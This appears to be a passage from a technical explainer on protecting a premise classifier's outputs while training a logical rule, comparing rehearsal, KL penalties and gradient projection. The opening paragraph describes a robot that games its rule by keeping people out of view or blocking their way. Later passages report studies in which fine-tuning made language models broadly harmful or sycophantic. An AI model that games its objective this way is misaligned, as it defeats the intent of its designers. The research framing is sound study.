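*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* describes a stricter requirement that the system never prevent the environment from meeting the assumptions made about it. Designers can guarantee this by choosing assumptions that the environment can meet whatever the system does. The robot, for example, could get the premise "a person is in the room" from a fixed ceiling camera. It couldn't then make the premise false by turning its own camera, though it might still drive people out by blocking their way.

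A useful check is to record how often the saved detector classifies the premise as true, with and without the rule in training. If people are in view for 30% of the robot's working time without the rule and 5% with it, the robot has learned to keep people out of view. Testing it in a fixed set of scenes with people in view would then show whether it has also learned to slow down.

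## Training the shared layers while holding the premise's outputs in place

For the rule to improve the features that "raven" and "black" share, its updates must reach the shared layers. The program can then only limit how much those updates change the premise's outputs. It can keep training on labelled premise examples, penalise departures from the premise's earlier outputs, or remove from each update the part that would change them. Most research on these methods comes from continual learning, which studies how to train a network on new tasks without losing old ones. None of the experiments below includes a logical rule.

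### Rehearsing the premise's labels

Rehearsal adds labelled premise examples to every batch. With the premise detached in the first term, the loss becomes

L = a(1 − c) + μ · (label loss of the premise on the rehearsed examples).

The labels counteract changes that the rule causes in the premise's outputs, and μ sets how strongly. Choosing the labeled examples is difficult because each label mainly holds the outputs in place for inputs similar to its own.

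In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues show how narrow this protection can be. They trained a small language model to name a colour for each pair of a point and a trigger word, then retrained it to swap the colours when the trigger was a word such as "happy". The model was meant to keep its original answers for the other trigger words, but its accuracy on them fell to zero. Adding examples for one word from another category, such as a food, restored accuracy on that word but did little for other words, even in the same category. With examples for five words, the gains often spread to other categories.

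Training a language model on harmful medical advice can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, and two studies of rehearsal as a way to prevent this got different results. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025) mixed in 5% ordinary examples, about 270, and the share of harmful answers to general questions fell from 19.8% to 4.4%. When Azarbal and colleagues mixed in about 300 examples of good behaviour, the model's general behaviour got slightly worse. The studies used different models, but they also used different examples. Kaczér and colleagues sampled from a broad collection, and Azarbal and colleagues also got better results with a more diverse set. For "raven", a few labels spread across many kinds of photograph would probably help more than many labels on one kind.

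Heavy rehearsal can also cancel most of the gain from the new training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to refuse harmful requests, which raised its score on one safety test from 44.8 to 63.6. With 10,000 general examples mixed in, the score reached only 46.9.

### Penalising departures from the earlier outputs

A penalty needs no labels. Before constraint training, the program records the premise's output a₀ on each photograph, for instance with a saved copy. It then adds this term to the loss:

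λ · [−a₀ log a − (1 − a₀) log(1 − a)].

The term is smallest when a equals a₀, and it pushes the premise's logit back with strength λ(a₀ − a). *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) used such a penalty to add new tasks to an image classifier. It recorded the old network's responses to the new task's images and trained the network to keep producing them.

The program can therefore apply the penalty to the unlabelled photographs on which the rule acts. A penalty applied only to labelled photographs would do little to constrain the premise's outputs on the others. But *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) notes that the new task's inputs may be a poor sample of the old task's. A penalty on photographs of ravens, for example, may not prevent new false alarms on crows.

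In the worked example, the penalty has no effect on the first step, because a still equals a₀, but it resists the drift after that. If the couplings stay constant and the steps are small, a penalty with λ = 1 keeps "raven" above 0.80, and one with λ = 10 keeps it above 0.87. "Raven" returns to 0.88 as "black" approaches 1 and the rule's push fades. While the penalty fully offsets the drift, "black" rises about 27% more slowly for the same push from the rule, because raising "raven" through the shared layers lowers "black".

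Azarbal and colleagues got better results from their 300 examples with a penalty than with rehearsal. Their penalty used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single sigmoid output has the same gradient as the term above. The penalty may have worked better because a language model's recorded output gives a probability for every possible next word, whereas a label gives only one word. A single premise output has no such extra detail, so the penalty's advantage may be smaller for a premise classifier.

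The penalty should cover only the premise, because a penalty that also covered "black" would directly oppose the rule. Kaczér and colleagues applied a KL penalty to the same outputs that the new training was meant to change. On arithmetic problems with swapped operator symbols, the model got at most 1% right with the penalty, compared with 30–38% without it. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese.

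Another option is to penalise changes in the features, but this barely reduced harmful answers in the same study. With legal advice as the training data, 26.8% of answers were harmful with the feature penalty, compared with 25.3% with no protection and 2.2% with the KL penalty.

### Removing the part that changes the premise

Projection changes the update itself. The program computes the rule's gradient g and the gradient ∇p of the premise's logit, both over the shared layers, and replaces g with

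g̃ = g − [(g·∇p) / (∇p·∇p)] ∇p.

The program subtracts from g, the gradient of the new loss, its component along ∇p. The result is perpendicular to ∇p, so a step along it leaves the premise's output unchanged to first order. To hold the output in place for several photographs, the program first makes their premise gradients perpendicular to one another, then subtracts the component of g along each. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method and proved that the projected gradient still gives a descent direction for the new loss, unless it is zero.

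In the worked example, the premise head is u = (2, 0) and the consequent head is v = (−1, 1). Removing v's component along u leaves (0, 1). The step then changes the shared matrix only in a direction orthogonal to u, so "raven" stays at 0.88. The logit for "black" rises by 0.346 instead of 0.520. Half of that increase comes through the shared layers and half through its own head.

Over a whole run, the projection does not slow training here. With very small steps, raising "black" from 0.27 to 0.88 takes about 18% fewer steps with the projection than without it, partly because the premise stays at 0.88 and the rule's push does not weaken. With frozen layers, it takes about three times as many steps as with the projection.

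How much the projection slows learning depends on the angle between the heads. With linear shared layers, "black" keeps a fraction 1 − cos² of the first-order progress it would otherwise make through them, where cos is the cosine of that angle. For two random heads with 50 features, a typical cosine is 0.14, which leaves 98% of the progress. A cosine of 0.9 leaves 19%, and 0.99 leaves only 2%. If the heads point in the same or exactly opposite directions, none remains, and "black" can learn only through its own head. Projection therefore slows learning least when the heads are nearly perpendicular, which is also when there is little drift to prevent.

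### Where the protection ends

In this small network, protecting the training photograph protects every other photograph too, because u is fixed and the projected step never moves features along u. If the program protects only the photograph with pixels (0.6, 0.8), the premise's output on the training photograph still falls by 0.222, compared with 0.346 without projection. As with the pull of labels, the protection weakens quickly as the photographs overlap less.

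In a deeper network, the output for a protected photograph still changes slightly at each step, by an amount that grows with the square of the step size. Halving the learning rate quarters this error at each step but doubles the number of steps needed, so the total error roughly halves. Farajtabar and colleagues found that their method performed worse with large learning rates.

They tested it on five versions of the handwritten digits, each with its pixels shuffled differently, and protected 200 examples per version. Projection prevented a large part of the forgetting, but not all of it. After training on all five versions in turn, the network classified 79.5% of the first version correctly, compared with 60.6% for ordinary training and 93.2% for training on all versions together.

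One source of error in that test is that the stored gradients go out of date. Continual learning usually assumes that the old data are gone, so the program computes the gradients once. Sun and colleagues instead recomputed theirs during safety training, and this mattered for answers to factual questions:

| Safety training | Factual questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.33 |
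| No projection | 1.57 |
| Projection, gradients never recomputed | 1.50 |
| Projection, recomputed every 10 steps | 2.91 |
| Projection, recomputed every 5 steps | 3.35 |

The scores are low throughout, and other abilities showed no such clear pattern. Recomputing is possible for a rule because the premise photographs are still available.

Sun and colleagues protected whole abilities with only one or two average gradients, each computed from 50 to 200 examples. An average gradient for truthful answers restored the factual score to 3.17%, but one for helpful answers restored it only to 1.94%. For a premise, averaging has the further weakness that it holds only the average logit in place, so one raven's logit can fall by 0.3 while another's rises by 0.3.

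The program can average gradients of either the logit or the label loss. Farajtabar and colleagues recommend using gradients of the model's own outputs, which here means the logit, because the loss gradient almost vanishes on examples that the network already fits well. If the network gives nine labelled ravens a probability of 0.99 and a tenth 0.50, the uncertain raven has about 85% of the weight in the average of their loss gradients, and the nine that most need to stay recognised share the rest.

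**Adam can undo the projection.** In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) suggest passing projected gradients to any optimiser, including Adam. But Adam then rescales each parameter's gradient separately. Suppose u = (1, −2) and v = (3, 1). The projection turns v into (2.8, 1.4), which is perpendicular to u. The sign method, which Adam resembles early in training, turns both v and its projection into (1, 1), so the premise drifts just as it would without the projection. To avoid this, the program should project the update after Adam's scaling and averaging, then check that the result still raises the consequent.

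### Protecting every feature instead of one output

A stricter kind of projection keeps a layer's outputs the same on the protected inputs. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, collect the main directions of a layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix M and replace the layer's gradient G with

G − G M Mᵀ.

This takes far less memory than storing gradients for the whole network, but it prevents changes that would help "black" without affecting "raven". If the worked photograph is the protected one, the shared matrix cannot change on that step, so "black" gains only 0.173, as it does with frozen layers.

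The strict version also uses up the directions available for training sooner. If a layer has 50 inputs, fifty photographs with independent features use up all of its directions, and the layer can no longer change. Protecting only a single output uses up at most one direction per photograph among all the shared parameters. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) argues that large networks have so many directions that such constraints are less of a problem than they seem.

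Methods for editing individual facts in language models use the strict version. They restrict each edit to the null space, the set of changes that have no effect on the protected inputs. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that realistic protected inputs usually fill every direction, which leaves no changes in the exact null space. AlphaEdit, a widely used method, therefore treats directions that the protected inputs use only weakly as free, which lets a little of each edit leak into the protected knowledge. Over 2,000 edits to a model with eight billion parameters, the leak kept growing and was often larger than with an older method that used a penalty.

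Liu and colleagues responded by adding the penalty back to the projection and also protecting earlier edits. They report that the combination still worked after 10,000 edits. Training a rule also takes thousands of steps, so an approximate projection alone can't be relied on to hold its premise's outputs in place.

In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use the null space in safety training. They project a reinforcement learning method's updates into it and report almost no loss on seven tests of general ability. They dropped the usual KL penalty because it pulled the model back towards its earlier, less safe answers.

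### Intervening only when the losses conflict

It does no harm if the premise's output rises on an example labelled as a raven, so a program can block only the updates that make the premise's output worse on labelled examples. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) stores old examples and projects an update only if it would raise the loss on an old task. The paper argues that training on the stored examples instead would likely overfit them. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) argues that using the examples only as constraints wastes them, and recommends training on them as well.

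Methods for training several tasks at once use a similar idea. When two tasks' loss gradients conflict, Yu and colleagues project each away from the other. For a rule, it is desirable to project only the rule's gradient. In the worked example, projecting the "raven" label's gradient away from the rule's would halve the label's effect on the premise through the shared layers.

Du and colleagues add a helper task's gradient to the shared layers only when its cosine with the main task's gradient is not negative, and otherwise discard it entirely. With "raven" as the main task, the rule's first step would not reach the shared layers. They proved that the main task still converges if the steps are small enough. But in their test with dissimilar image classes, the method started blocking the harmful task only after about 15,000 training steps, possibly because noise makes the cosine unreliable.

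*Recon* (2023) found that such methods reduced the number of conflicts only slightly, and in some cases increased it. It instead finds the layers with the most conflict and gives each task its own copy of them. For a rule, the premise and consequent would each have their own copy of those layers and share the rest.

### Cost, guarantees and mistaken premises

The table assumes that the program projects only the rule's updates, and that other losses can still change the premise.

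| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Guarantee against the rule's updates | Can new labels correct a mistaken premise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Labelled premise examples | Training on those examples | None | Yes |
| Penalty | Recorded outputs | Training on the penalised inputs | None in general, but a larger λ allows less drift | Only in part |
| Projection | Premise gradients on protected inputs | Storing or recomputing the gradients | No first-order change on those inputs | Yes |

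Recorded outputs take almost no space, but stored gradients take a lot. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) points out that memory and computation both grow with the number of gradients times the number of parameters. For 200 photographs and a network with 100 million shared parameters, the gradients take 80 gigabytes. Recomputing them avoids most of the storage but needs a separate backward pass for each photograph.

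No method was clearly best in the experiments. In Azarbal and colleagues' test with medical advice, a KL penalty was one of the two best methods. In a second test, where a model learned mathematics from examples that also taught it to agree with users, projection gave the best balance, but the results varied widely across six runs. A penalty on the rule's own inputs is the easiest to try first because it needs no labels or changes to the optimiser.

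The penalty's main weakness is that it also preserves mistakes. Suppose the old classifier gave a photograph of a crow 0.88 for "raven", and someone now labels it "not a raven". If the penalty stays on with λ = 1, the label and the penalty balance at 0.44. With λ = 10 they balance at 0.80, so the crow is still classified as a raven. Deleting the recorded output as soon as a photograph gets a label fixes the problem for that crow, but similar unlabelled crows keep their recorded outputs, which continue to reinforce the mistake.

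The program projects only the rule's gradient, so training on the labels can still correct the network's output for the crow. Continual learning methods project the gradient of every new loss. Projecting the label updates in the same way would block the correction on any protected photograph.
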